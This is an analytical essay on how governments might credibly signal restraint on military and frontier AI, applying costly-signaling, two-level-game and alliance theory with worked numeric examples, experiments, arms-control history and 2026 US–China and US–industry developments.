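In an invented example, a firm is equally likely to have good or bad prospects. A good firm earns 10 if its competitor is unsure about it, but only 6 if the competitor learns the market is attractive and expands. A bad firm earns 4 in either case. The firm needs 2 from investors, who ask for a share of profits that lets them break even on average. If investors can't tell the firms apart, they expect an average profit of 7 and take two-sevenths, so the good firm keeps about 7.1 and the bad one about 2.9. If the good firm reveals itself, it earns 6, gives investors 2 and keeps 4. Investors can then identify the bad firm too, and it keeps 2. Both types do better when nobody can tell them apart, even though the good firm then pays investors about 2.9 instead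 of 2.

Gertner and colleagues' main result is that the reasonable outcomes are those that maximize the firm's gross profits, averaged over its possible types. Earlier work had concentrated on separating outcomes, but in their model the reasonable outcomes are often all pooling. For a restrained government, the equivalent of the firm's competitor is an ally that hedges once it is sure the government will hold back, so silence can benefit the government, as it can in the cheap-talk model.

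The firm's example also shows that the number *n* is a simplification. An ally reacts to what it infers from the signal, so it will hedge more, and the penalty will be larger, if the signal is convincing than if every government sends it.

### Four kinds of cost

Costs also differ in when the speaker pays them and in what could cancel them. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) sorts costs along both dimensions, adding installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. In his examples, building a nuclear base on an ally's soil is a sunk cost, while maintaining it is an installment cost, which the owner keeps paying whether or not anyone challenges it. A bomb shelter is a reducible cost because the state pays for it at once, but it makes a later war, and so a threat to fight, less costly to carry out.

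*Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was probably the first sustained application of this scheme to AI. In it, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner gave examples of each kind of signal.

| Kind of cost | When the speaker pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
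| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a speaker who reneges pays | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in test facilities |
| Installment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for chips in data centers |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the speaker can earn it back | More interpretable models, work on standards, alternative design principles |

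Several of these measures cost the government less than they seem to. A licensing rule burdens companies more than the state that imposes it, and established firms may welcome a rule that keeps out new competitors. A test facility is useful to a military that wants reliable autonomous weapons as well as to one that wants fewer of them, so an unrestrained government could build one for its own purposes and gain its rival's trust as well. To judge such a measure, an outsider would have to compare its net cost to a restrained government with its net cost to an unrestrained one, and the headline budget shows neither.

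### Which costs people respond to

Quek tested the four kinds in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each group read about a different kind of cost, such as a sunk cost or one that X would incur only if it backed down. Within each group, Quek randomly set the cost at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

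| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs, tied hands and installments, a small cost was no more convincing than none. Ratings were slightly lower with a small cost, though chance could explain the difference. Quek takes this as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve, since the speaker could have paid more and chose not to. High sunk costs and tightly tied hands did raise credibility. High installment costs seemed to raise it too, but the difference from a costless threat was not statistically significant. People may discount future payments or doubt that the speaker will keep making them. Both explanations would also apply to a promise of annual inspections.

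Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step. Quek suggests that a speaker who can get its money back by keeping its word has an obvious motive to keep it. But part of the rise may come from the wording. At a cost of zero, the four groups were rating essentially the same threat, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The reducible-cost group started lowest and so had the most room to rise. At a cost of 10, its rating was almost the same as the tied-hands group's.

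Quek deliberately gave the countries in the experiment no names, no history and no allies or voters who might reward the threat, so *n* was zero. The experiment also tested threats, with Country X recovering its payment by fighting. The evidence applies to restraint only if a government would instead recover its payment by holding back, for example by reclaiming a deposit.

Quek describes an earlier study of his in which players given high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents gave way just as often without the signal. As in the Princeton experiment, only the senders reasoned as the theory says they should. Experiments in *Untying Hands* (2021) show that an opponent can reduce the public penalty for backing down from a threat through reassurance, a counterthreat or an appeal to norms, so the state a threat is meant to convince partly controls how tightly it binds the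 sender.

Real governments may also pay attention to the wrong things. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* argues that political leaders sometimes ignore costly signals in favor of less costly but more vivid information, such as a personal impression of the other leader, while intelligence services focus on the adversary's arsenal. An expensive AI testing program might persuade neither the leaders nor the intelligence services.

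### When the insincere state has more to gain

The inspection example assumed that both types valued the rival's belief equally. This may be false for very powerful AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival if AI gave it overwhelming power. In their model, a rival that isn't convinced starts a preventive war before the power shifts.

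Suppose such a war would be a loss of 10 for the United States, and dominating the rival afterwards is worth 20 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would accept up to 30, because it would also get to dominate the rival. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive government from signaling would therefore deter the restrained one too. Patell and Guest show that installment costs fail for the same reason. Other audiences could make the signal credible only if they rewarded the restrained government by at least 20 more than the aggressive one for the same visible act, and it's hard to see how they would know which to reward.

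Tied hands can reassure the rival without revealing which type of government it faces. If either type would lose at least 20 by using its power against the rival, both would make the pledge and neither would break it. A deposit of 20 or more, forfeited if the government breaks its word, would have the same effect. Patell and Guest consider such reducible costs among the more promising options, though they admit that states have little experience with them. Other audiences matter when the government decides whether to break the pledge. If American voters would give it a reward worth 5 for domination, the penalty has to be at least 25.

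The government's intentions may also change after it has signaled. If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being dominated, then under Patell and Guest's formula it holds back only while the chance of a restrained government turning aggressive is at most 10 percent, and a single election could raise the chance above that.

These are the hardest conditions the argument allows. Patell and Guest stress that rivals are unsure whether AI can confer such dominance and whether the United States is on course to get it, so a modest increase in their confidence might be enough. A pledge about human control of military decisions also involves much lower stakes than national survival, and the two types probably differ less in what they would gain from being believed.

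### CSET's cases, three years on

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four kinds of cost to three cases: military AI and autonomy, US promotion of "democratic AI" (systems designed around human rights, privacy and civil liberties), and how companies develop and release large language models. The last case included OpenAI's decision to publish a "system card" describing GPT-4's risks and tests alongside the model, and Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot Claude.

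The democratic AI case comes closest to the net-cost problem. Imbrie and colleagues warned that this message could cause a rift with partners who don't share democratic values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. They called such signals inadvertently costly. A cost that a government didn't foresee still lowers *n*, but it can't show much about the government's intentions because the government never chose to accept it.

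They use the term "multivalent signaling" for sending more than one signal, and note that the signals can reinforce or contradict each other. In the inspection example, a government facing *n* = −4 because of a worried ally might add a second signal, such as air-defense batteries for that ally. If the batteries cost 0.5 and halve the penalty to 2, the restrained government gains 0.5 overall, so it will send both signals. But more signals also give listeners more to misread. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* concedes that signals can be noisy and occasionally confuse some audiences, but still considers them necessary. It recommends rehearsing them in tabletop exercises and in talks with both allies and competitors.

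Much of the democratic AI case is now out of date. Two months after the report, Daniels discussed President Joe Biden's executive order on responsible AI in an op-ed listed in CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023). Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025, which would have shown any rival relying on it as a tied-hands signal that it did not bind the next president. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) quotes his later declaration that it is US policy "to do whatever it takes to lead the world" in AI.

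The researchers also hoped that matching messages from government and industry would make commitments more credible. But in early 2026 the Department of War, which wanted AI models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, got into a public dispute with Anthropic. The Federation of American Scientists, in *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026), commented that company red lines function mainly as signaling unless technical and contractual safeguards enforce them. A foreign observer could reasonably take the company's dispute with a powerful customer as a sign of some sincerity, and also become more doubtful about the government's own restraint because of it.

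The company examples have changed in different ways. System cards are now routine among leading developers, so publishing one no longer sets a firm apart. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment when its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Yet an actual delay probably costs a company more than it did in 2023. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers must earn back a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay shortens that period.

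The reward for delaying may have grown as well. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus accuses Anthropic of winning publicity by presenting a model as dangerous and then selling it with some guardrails added. He compares this to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. His charge is about motive, which outsiders can't observe, and a sincerely worried company would get the same headlines. If the publicity brings in more customers than the delay loses, a company with no safety concerns would delay too. A government that cited the delay to show a rival that its industry is cautious would then be offering very weak evidence.

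## Audiences at home: legislatures, voters and AI companies

Approval and punishment at home make up much of *n*, the net reward that a government gets from audiences other than the rival for sending a signal. Domestic groups also help determine whether the government keeps its word. A legislature can refuse to pay for inspections, a company can sue, and voters can elect someone who cancels the program. A rival that is sure of a government's sincerity must therefore still judge whether that government can keep its word.

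### The two-level game

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes a leader who plays at two tables at once, with foreign governments at one and legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers at the other. The leader can vary the rhetoric a little between tables, but what he agrees to at one has consequences at both.

Putnam calls the bargaining between governments Level I and the decision at home on whether to accept the result Level II. A country's win-set is all the Level I agreements that would win the necessary majority at Level II in a yes-or-no vote. The vote is yes or no because any amendment would need the other government's consent. Two governments can therefore agree only on something in both win-sets.

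Suppose a scale of restraint runs from 0, no limits on AI, to 10, a complete halt to frontier training and military deployment. State A's constituencies would accept any joint level from 2 to 6, and State B's would accept any from 4 to 9, so the two governments can agree on anything from 4 to 6. Then A's AI companies gain enough support in the legislature to block anything above 3. A's win-set shrinks to the range from 2 to 3 and no longer overlaps with B's, so no agreement is possible, even though neither government has changed its mind about AI.

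A weaker veto would have helped A's negotiators. Suppose A's government wants as little restraint as possible, B's wants as much as possible, and they split the difference. With the original win-sets they settle on 5. If the companies can block anything above 5, the overlap runs from 4 to 5 and the governments settle on 4.5. If the companies can block anything above 4, only 4 is left, which is the best agreement A could get from B. If they can block 4 as well, the governments cannot reach an agreement. Putnam credits Schelling with the idea that a negotiator gains power from being visibly unable to concede, and notes that American negotiators often exploit it. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

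But the more a government uses this tactic, complaining about what its legislature and companies won't allow, the more a rival will doubt that it can keep the promises it does make. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its word, from involuntary defection, in which it can't get its promise approved at home. Japanese Prime Minister Eisaku Sato, for instance, could not keep a promise about textiles he had made to President Richard Nixon.

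Suppose nobody knows A's upper limit exactly, and B thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 7. A pledge at level 4 then has a 75 percent chance of winning domestic approval, and one at level 5 has a 50 percent chance. If B also sees only a 57 percent chance that A's government is sincere, as in an earlier example, it should expect A to keep a level-5 pledge about 29 percent of the time. A perfect costly signal would raise that only to 50 percent, because it would show B that A's government is sincere but not whether A's legislature will approve the pledge. If A breaks the pledge, B may not be able to tell whether the government abandoned it or the legislature blocked it, since a president who has lost interest in a pledge can always blame Congress.

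Pressure from abroad can help a leader at home. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and US President Jimmy Carter agreed to free domestic oil prices. Officials in Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's office wanted the stimulus but had little hope of getting it past the finance ministry and the central bank. Schmidt posed as reluctant and let his foreign allies push him into it. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press them harder on oil imports. An official in Washington who favors human control of weapons might likewise welcome a demand for it from abroad. The demand would probably help more if it came from London or Tokyo than from Beijing, because opponents could attack any concession to Beijing as weakness.

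### Pledges that nobody votes on

Putnam counts as ratification any decision at home that an agreement needs to take effect, with or without a formal vote. In one of his examples, labor unions that refuse to cooperate with an austerity program have failed to ratify their government's deal with the International Monetary Fund. A US president can declare restraint on AI without the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs, but the declaration still depends on several other decisions at home, most of them made out of public view.

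A pledge that an officer will approve every major strike depends on four decisions. Each year, Congress must fund the officers, their training and communications links that withstand jamming. Procurement officials must require an approval step in their contracts, and one who buys drone software without it undermines the pledge, perhaps without having heard of it. Someone must investigate a commander who ignores the rule, which is awkward if the strike succeeded. The next government must then leave all this in place. If each decision has an 80 percent chance of supporting the pledge, independently of the others, all four will support it only 41 percent of the time. A determined president can raise those odds because he influences every decision except the next government's.

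States sometimes keep informal pledges. Germany and Japan carried out their side of the Bonn bargain more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, so he could have accepted their concessions and done nothing in return. Congress still opposed him, but in April 1979 he decided to free prices gradually by administrative action. Putnam argues that breaking the promise would have done serious political and diplomatic damage. Carter also had the power to act without Congress, and key economic officials wanted the policy anyway. A president can similarly restrain his own armed forces without Congress, but usually needs a law to restrain private AI companies.

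A rival will also consider who might govern next. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) formally models international bargaining with an election ahead. It shows that hawks have more leverage to renegotiate an agreement after the vote, because they can credibly threaten to walk away when a dove could not. If voters choose candidates with the future in mind, this advantage can lead hawks to reject deals that would benefit both sides now and, in extreme cases, to accept worse deals than doves would. A rival that expects a hawk to win the next election may therefore hold back some concessions and treat today's declaration as open to renegotiation.

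### Who can afford to declare restraint

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that both hawkish and dovish leaders can make peaceful gestures toward an adversary, but that doves must concede more at home to win support for them. This qualifies the old saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a leader with a reputation for toughness can make such a gesture without seeming naive. They support their argument with a formal model and case studies of four nuclear arms agreements.

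In the model, each politician weighs consumption at home against influence abroad. If *m*D and *m*F are the shares of their resources that the home and foreign states devote to the military, the politician's payoff is

(1 − *m*D) + *g* × *m*D / (*m*D + *m*F).

The number *g* measures how much he values influence abroad, so hawks have a high *g* and doves a low one. Suppose both states spend 25 percent of their resources on the military and a treaty would cut both to 16 percent. The hawk's *g* is 1 and the dove's is 0.64.

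| | No treaty | Treaty, and the rival complies | Treaty, and the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

A dovish president would sign the treaty even if he knew the rival would cheat, because he wants to spend less anyway. A hawkish one would sign only if he expected the rival to comply. Because a president knows more about the rival than most senators do, they can take a hawk's signature, but not a dove's, as evidence that the treaty is safe.

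The rival has more reason to suspect the hawk, the president whom senators find easier to believe. Once the rival has cut its own spending to 16 percent, the formula implies that the hawk would do best by going back up to 24 percent, while the dove would do best by staying at 16. Kreps and colleagues don't examine the rival's suspicion, since the foreign state in their model makes no strategic choices, but it matters for AI, where one declaration has to persuade both audiences.

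A dovish president can win over doubtful senators by getting an endorsement from a colleague of theirs who understands the weapons and is more hawkish than they are. The endorser can demand concessions in return, usually more military spending in areas that the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions the ratification premium. Senators can learn something from the endorsement even when they know the president made concessions to get it, because they can see how much the endorser got, and he would demand more to support an unsafe treaty than a safe one.

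| Agreement | President | What he paid at home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | Money for a new submarine and bomber, which his administration wanted anyway | Senate approved, 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | A larger increase in defense spending than he had requested | Carter withdrew the treaty |
| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | Little beyond reassurances | Senate approved unanimously |
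| New START, 2010 | Barack Obama, Democrat | About $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernization | Senate approved, 71–26 |

Carter's staff calculated in November 1978 that they had to win over 20 of 24 undecided senators to ratify SALT II. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom others followed on military questions, wanted the defense budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent in real terms, while Carter had asked for 3. Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent on December 12, 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month, and after that no increase Carter could afford would have saved the treaty. To win support for New START, Obama offered $80 billion in May 2010 and added more after Republicans gained seats in the midterm elections. Senator Jon Kyl, whom Obama had courted for over a year, withdrew his support anyway, but another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed the treaty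 with the funding package intact.

Four cases are too few to settle the matter. In both pairs the Democrat came second, after relations with Moscow had worsened, which may partly explain why the Democrat had to concede more. Kreps and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders can't easily distinguish a senator's principled objections from a wish to deny the president a victory.

A president who wanted Congress to support AI restraint might have to make similar concessions to hawks, such as funding autonomous drones or tightening controls on selling advanced chips to China. Congress was considering several bills on chip sales and smuggling in September 2026, as Harding (2026) noted in *Xi Comes to Washington*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He urged the administration to reject any agreement that weakens chip controls and to remain skeptical of AI guardrails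 that nobody can enforce or verify.

Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama promised to win Senate support. Beijing would object to chip controls, so a president who offered them to senators might lose China's cooperation. Offering more drones instead would restore some of the capability that the pledge was supposed to limit. Chinese analysts would take both the pledge and the concession into account, while voters would probably hear only about the pledge.

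### When the opposition agrees

An opposition party can also make a government's statement more believable abroad. Schultz (1998), in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises*, modeled a crisis in which a government and an opposition party each declare publicly whether they support the use of force, while a rival state listens to both. Voters later judge the parties by the outcome. In the model, war is less likely when the opposition states its own position, because the rival learns more about what the government is willing to do.

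Governing and opposition parties compete for the same voters, so they rarely want to hide the same facts. If a war looks likely to bring heavy losses and be unpopular, the opposition gains by speaking against it, which exposes a bluff. The opposition gains by supporting a war that looks easy and popular, and its support confirms the threat. Schultz, in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, tests this against data on roughly 1,800 crises between 1816 and 1984. He estimates that a state that becomes a democracy is a third to a half less likely to start a crisis, other things being equal. That fits the idea that oppositions discourage bluffing, but other features of democracy could produce the same pattern, so he also examines four British cases, including the Suez crisis of 1956, in which ministers worried about what the opposition would say.

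The same reasoning applies to a pledge of restraint if the opposition has some idea whether the government is actually restrained. Suppose the rival sees a 40 percent chance that it is, and every government makes the pledge, restrained or not, so the pledge alone doesn't change that estimate. The opposition endorses the pledge 80 percent of the time if the government is restrained and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. An endorsement then raises the rival's estimate to about 73 percent, and a refusal lowers it to about 14 percent.

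However, an opposition party may know much less about classified AI programs than about the popularity of a war, and the rival also has to consider why the party objects to a pledge. Some doves may call the pledge too weak, as Representative Ansari's call for a ban on superintelligence suggests some Democrats would. The rival may then conclude that the government is giving up very little. If hawks call the pledge reckless, the rival learns that they might cancel it after the next election, but also that it probably contains real limits. The most useful endorsement would come from hawks who could win that election.

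*Opposition Politics and International Crises* raises a further objection to Schultz's model, in which the opposition can only provide information. An opposition that controls political resources can also directly limit what the government does. In the United States, a party that holds one chamber of Congress can refuse to fund human approval of strikes, so its agreement matters beyond the information it conveys.

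### What voters would reward

American voters seem to favor restraint on AI, at least in general terms. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred speed. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, reported in 2024 that 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over a race to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The institute's question described caution as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which probably made that answer more attractive. Both polls predate the incidents and summits of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what voters think now.

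Broad approval may not bind a president if few people are paying attention, because people who have never heard of a pledge won't punish a leader for breaking it. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010 in which a majority of Americans supported New START but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. An AI pledge might get more attention than a treaty on warheads because many voters use AI, but they may not connect a chatbot with the rules for a missile battery.

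Voters who do notice may disagree about what deserves punishment. Kertzer and Brutger (*Decomposing Audience Costs*, 2016) used an experiment to separate two reasons people disapprove of a leader who threatens force and then backs down. Some dislike the inconsistency and others dislike the threat itself, and the total penalty depends heavily on which constituency the leader relies on.

A leader who abandons a promise of AI restraint becomes both inconsistent and more belligerent. Dovish voters would punish both, so the audience cost may be large for a leader who depends on them, whereas it could be small or even negative with hawkish voters. This gives a rival another reason to find a dove's pledge easier to believe than a hawk's.

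### Companies that have to keep the government's promise

Voters and legislators can stop a government from keeping a pledge on AI, and the government often depends on companies to carry it out. If a government promises that humans will approve major strikes, the engineers who build the targeting software decide whether the approving officer sees the evidence for each target or only a list of names and an approve button. A supplier that dislikes the pledge can follow its wording while making the human review ineffective. Governments depend on companies even more for frontier AI, because the company owns the model and the data center and has most of the knowledge needed to check them.

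Companies treat the pledge as a forecast. Suppose software with a proper approval step costs a firm 10 to develop and will bring in contracts worth 30 if the government enforces its promise, and nothing if it doesn't. The firm will develop the software if it thinks the chance of enforcement is at least one in three. A foreign observer who sees the firm hire people for the project can infer that it puts the odds at least that high, and the firm probably knows more than the observer about procurement officials' plans. The firm's spending is what Jervis calls an index, and it is harder to fake than a speech. The evidence is still ambiguous, because the firm may want the approval step for other customers or may also be developing a version without one.

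These forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If suppliers expect a pledge to lapse after the next election, they will keep the fully autonomous version ready, and the next government will be able to abandon the pledge easily. Reversing course would take years if suppliers had expected the pledge to last and stopped maintaining that version.

### The American record of 2026

Companies can hold a government to more restraint than it would choose, as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Department of War in early 2026. The company refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department argued that the law already governed such uses and that a private vendor shouldn't decide how the military operates. Anthropic answered that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that surveillance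 law didn't yet account for what AI could do. When the company still refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and the department declared it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court.

Company limits make it harder for a government to fall below a certain level of restraint, which can reassure a rival that doesn't trust the government. If the rival sees a 40 percent chance that the government is restrained, and thinks that the companies would stop an unrestrained government half the time, it should put the chance of restraint at 70 percent, which is 40 percent plus half of the remaining 60. If the companies lose their veto, the chance falls back to 40 percent.

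Trump moved to end such vetoes in June 2026 with a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, agencies must ensure that no company or other entity can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on. Trump also told agencies to adopt AI faster and to use models from several vendors. In May the department had announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, so it can more easily replace one that refuses a task.

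The administration's main reason was accountability. It argued that authority runs from the American people through their elected president to the soldier, and that a company that can switch off a system mid-operation stands outside that chain. This is a serious argument, since voters can't remove a company's chief executive. The administration also wanted what the White House called "technological overmatch against every adversary", and it blamed NSM-25, the Biden memorandum that Trump rescinded, for slowing adoption and creating dependence on single vendors. The critics' strongest reply is that the chain of command works only if the people at the top want restraint, and that a supplier's refusal was one of the few checks that didn't depend on them.

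The memorandum's effect on the credibility of American pledges is mixed. It reduces the risk of involuntary defection in military AI, because a president who wants an approval step need no longer worry that a supplier will alter it. But it also leaves a rival with less protection against a president who doesn't want an approval step. Much depends on the updated directive on autonomy in weapon systems that Trump ordered the secretary of war to issue. Trump also required annual reviews of key guidance so that it keeps up with the technology. These reviews can improve the rules quickly, but they give other states little assurance that the rules will last.

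On September 29, 2026, at the White House, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a statement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

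The vow could reassure investors and companies that feared a costly new law, and supporters who see AI as a race could be sure that Trump still meant to win it. But it also lowered the odds that he would ever make the accord compulsory. If one of the signatories had put those odds at 40 percent and now put them at 25, it would no longer pay for the approval software in the example above. Three days before the signing, Washington and Beijing had announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Beijing heard the vow too, and a Chinese official could easily conclude that Washington would talk about accidents but wouldn't compel its companies to do anything.

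The signatures reveal little because all six companies signed despite their different views on how cautious to be, which is another case of pooling. Outside auditors could reveal more by publishing their findings, which would give foreign governments evidence that neither the White House nor the companies fully control.

The administration can still punish a company without a statute by withholding contracts, as it did with Anthropic. That gives a voluntary accord some force. But the administration punished Anthropic for insisting on what the government saw as too much restraint. Other companies watching the dispute would have learned that refusing the military is dangerous. They have no comparable example of the administration punishing a company for doing too little about safety.

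American hawks object for a different reason. Harding argued before the September summit that Washington should judge it by what China did afterwards, not by the number of new agreements. On that view, even a legally binding accord would be a mistake if it slowed American companies while China's promises could not be verified. To satisfy both the hawks and the critics who distrust the companies, a president would need limits that were strict but conditional on China's conduct.

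### Beijing's own audiences

Ratification doesn't require elections. Putnam notes that Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930 under the constitution of the time. In China, a pledge on military AI has to be accepted by the generals who would be bound by it, the party's security officials and the ministries that promote the AI industry. Foreigners see little of this bargaining. In January 2026 China's defense ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general. The investigation may show that Xi Jinping can impose a pledge on the armed forces, which would make involuntary defection less likely. It also suggests that the generals would find it hard to punish Xi for breaking one, so the audience cost that Weeks found in many autocracies is probably smaller for him.

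China's government can instruct AI companies more directly than Washington can. Since 2023, it has required providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Beijing can therefore promise restraint by its companies with more confidence. But the same control makes the companies' support weaker evidence of Beijing's intentions. Schultz stresses that domestic support sends a strong signal when people give it freely, and a company that would endorse Xi's pledge whether or not he meant it gives a rival no evidence that he did.

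The government must nevertheless consider the companies' interests, and computing power is one of the largest. Harding quotes analysts who expect that a shortage of it may stop holding back China's AI industry within 24 to 36 months. While the shortage lasts, China gives up relatively little by pledging to limit frontier training, so American hawks will discount the pledge. Once the shortage ends, the same pledge will require Chinese companies to give up much more, and Beijing will have a stronger motive to drop it.

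American skeptics also judge China's promises on AI by how well it has kept its promises on trade. Harding points to slow purchases of American soybeans after the May summit in Beijing and to reports that a deal for Boeing aircraft was falling apart because China feared depending on American support. Beijing can't easily blame such delays on reluctant private buyers, as an elected government plausibly might, while also claiming that its companies will follow its orders on AI.

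## Allies who depend on the state's military strength

An ally that relies on extended deterrence may read its protector's pledge of restraint as a sign of weaker protection. It would probably lobby against the pledge first, since that takes little effort, but it may also arm itself or come to terms with the neighbor it fears.

An ally can sometimes win firmer commitments from its protector just by talking about arming itself. In January 2023, President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. In April, the United States promised to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed that South Korea would not acquire them.

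### Abandonment and entrapment

Not every ally dislikes restraint. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) describes allies as torn between the fear that their protector will fail to help them when they need it (abandonment) and the fear that it will drag them into a war over interests they don't fully share (entrapment). He credits both terms to the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum. Moving closer to the protector reduces the risk of abandonment but increases the risk of entrapment.

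An ally that worries that human approval will slow its protector down is afraid of being abandoned. An ally that fears entrapment will worry more that an automated American missile battery on its soil could mistake an airliner for an attack and start a war, so it may welcome a pledge of human control.

Suppose an ally would lose 100 if its neighbor attacked successfully and 60 in an accidental war between the neighbor and the protector. A pledge of human control cuts the chance of an accidental war from 4 percent to 2 percent, which is worth 1.2 to the ally. If the pledge also slows the protector's response and so raises the chance of a successful attack by 1 percentage point, the ally loses 1 and is still slightly better off. If the increase is 3 points, the ally loses 3 and has reason to lobby against the pledge. Two allies with the same interests could therefore take different positions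 on a pledge because they disagree about how much speed adds to deterrence.

The cheap-talk model implies that a government's pledge of restraint is less believable if its allies welcome it. In the mutual-discipline example, an unrestrained government was honest because it gained 3 from an ally that knew it could rely on forceful help. If the ally instead fears entrapment, a restrained government gains 1 when the ally recognizes it as restrained, and an unrestrained one loses 3 when recognized as unrestrained. Adding the rival's responses gives public totals of 4 and −5. The unrestrained government now wants to deceive both the ally and the rival, and it can try to do so with a single false pledge, so neither should believe the pledge. Some alarm among allies helps a sincere government because it gives an insincere one a reason not to make the same pledge.

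The protector also faces a dilemma. According to Snyder, it wants to restrain the ally without alienating it, and to deter the opponent without provoking it. A firm, explicit commitment gives it leverage over the opponent, while a weak, ambiguous one gives it leverage over the ally. Before the First World War, British Foreign Secretary Sir Edward Grey realized that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany. He could do little because he feared that both partners would abandon Britain if he tried to conciliate Berlin.

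Snyder thought that the United States and the Soviet Union could conciliate each other more easily than Grey could conciliate Germany, because their allies had little choice of protector in a world with two superpowers. American allies today may have more choice. Many trade heavily with China, and some could buy AI from it.

### What a promise to an ally tells a rival

A rival also learns from what a protector tells its ally. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2015) models this as a five-step game with three players, a protégé, a target and a third party that offers protection. These correspond to the ally, rival and protector here.

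1. The protector says, at no cost, whether it will fight for the ally.
2. The ally demands a share of something it disputes with the rival.
3. The rival accepts or refuses.
4. If the rival refuses, the ally drops the demand or fights.
5. If the ally fights, the protector joins in or stays out.

The protector and the rival each privately know how bad a war would be for them. The ally would rather fight with help than keep what it has, but would rather keep what it has than fight alone.

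If only a protector and its adversary were involved, the adversary would learn nothing from a purely verbal promise to fight. When there is also an ally, the promise matters because an ally that expects support demands more, which makes war more likely. A protector that doesn't intend to fight therefore has a reason not to promise that it will, since its ally might be destroyed in the resulting war.

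This example mostly uses Trager's numbers. An ally and its rival dispute a prize worth 1, of which the ally now holds 0.7. The ally would win a war 75 percent of the time with the protector's help and, in this version, 20 percent of the time alone. The protector values the prize as much as the ally does, and a willing protector would lose 0.2 by fighting. If the protector promises support, the ally demands the whole prize. A determined rival then fights, and a less determined one gives in. If the protector promises nothing, the ally keeps its 0.7.

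| Chance that the rival is determined | Unwilling protector's payoff from promising | Willing protector's payoff from promising | Who promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.87 | Both |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.78 | Willing only |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.64 | Neither |

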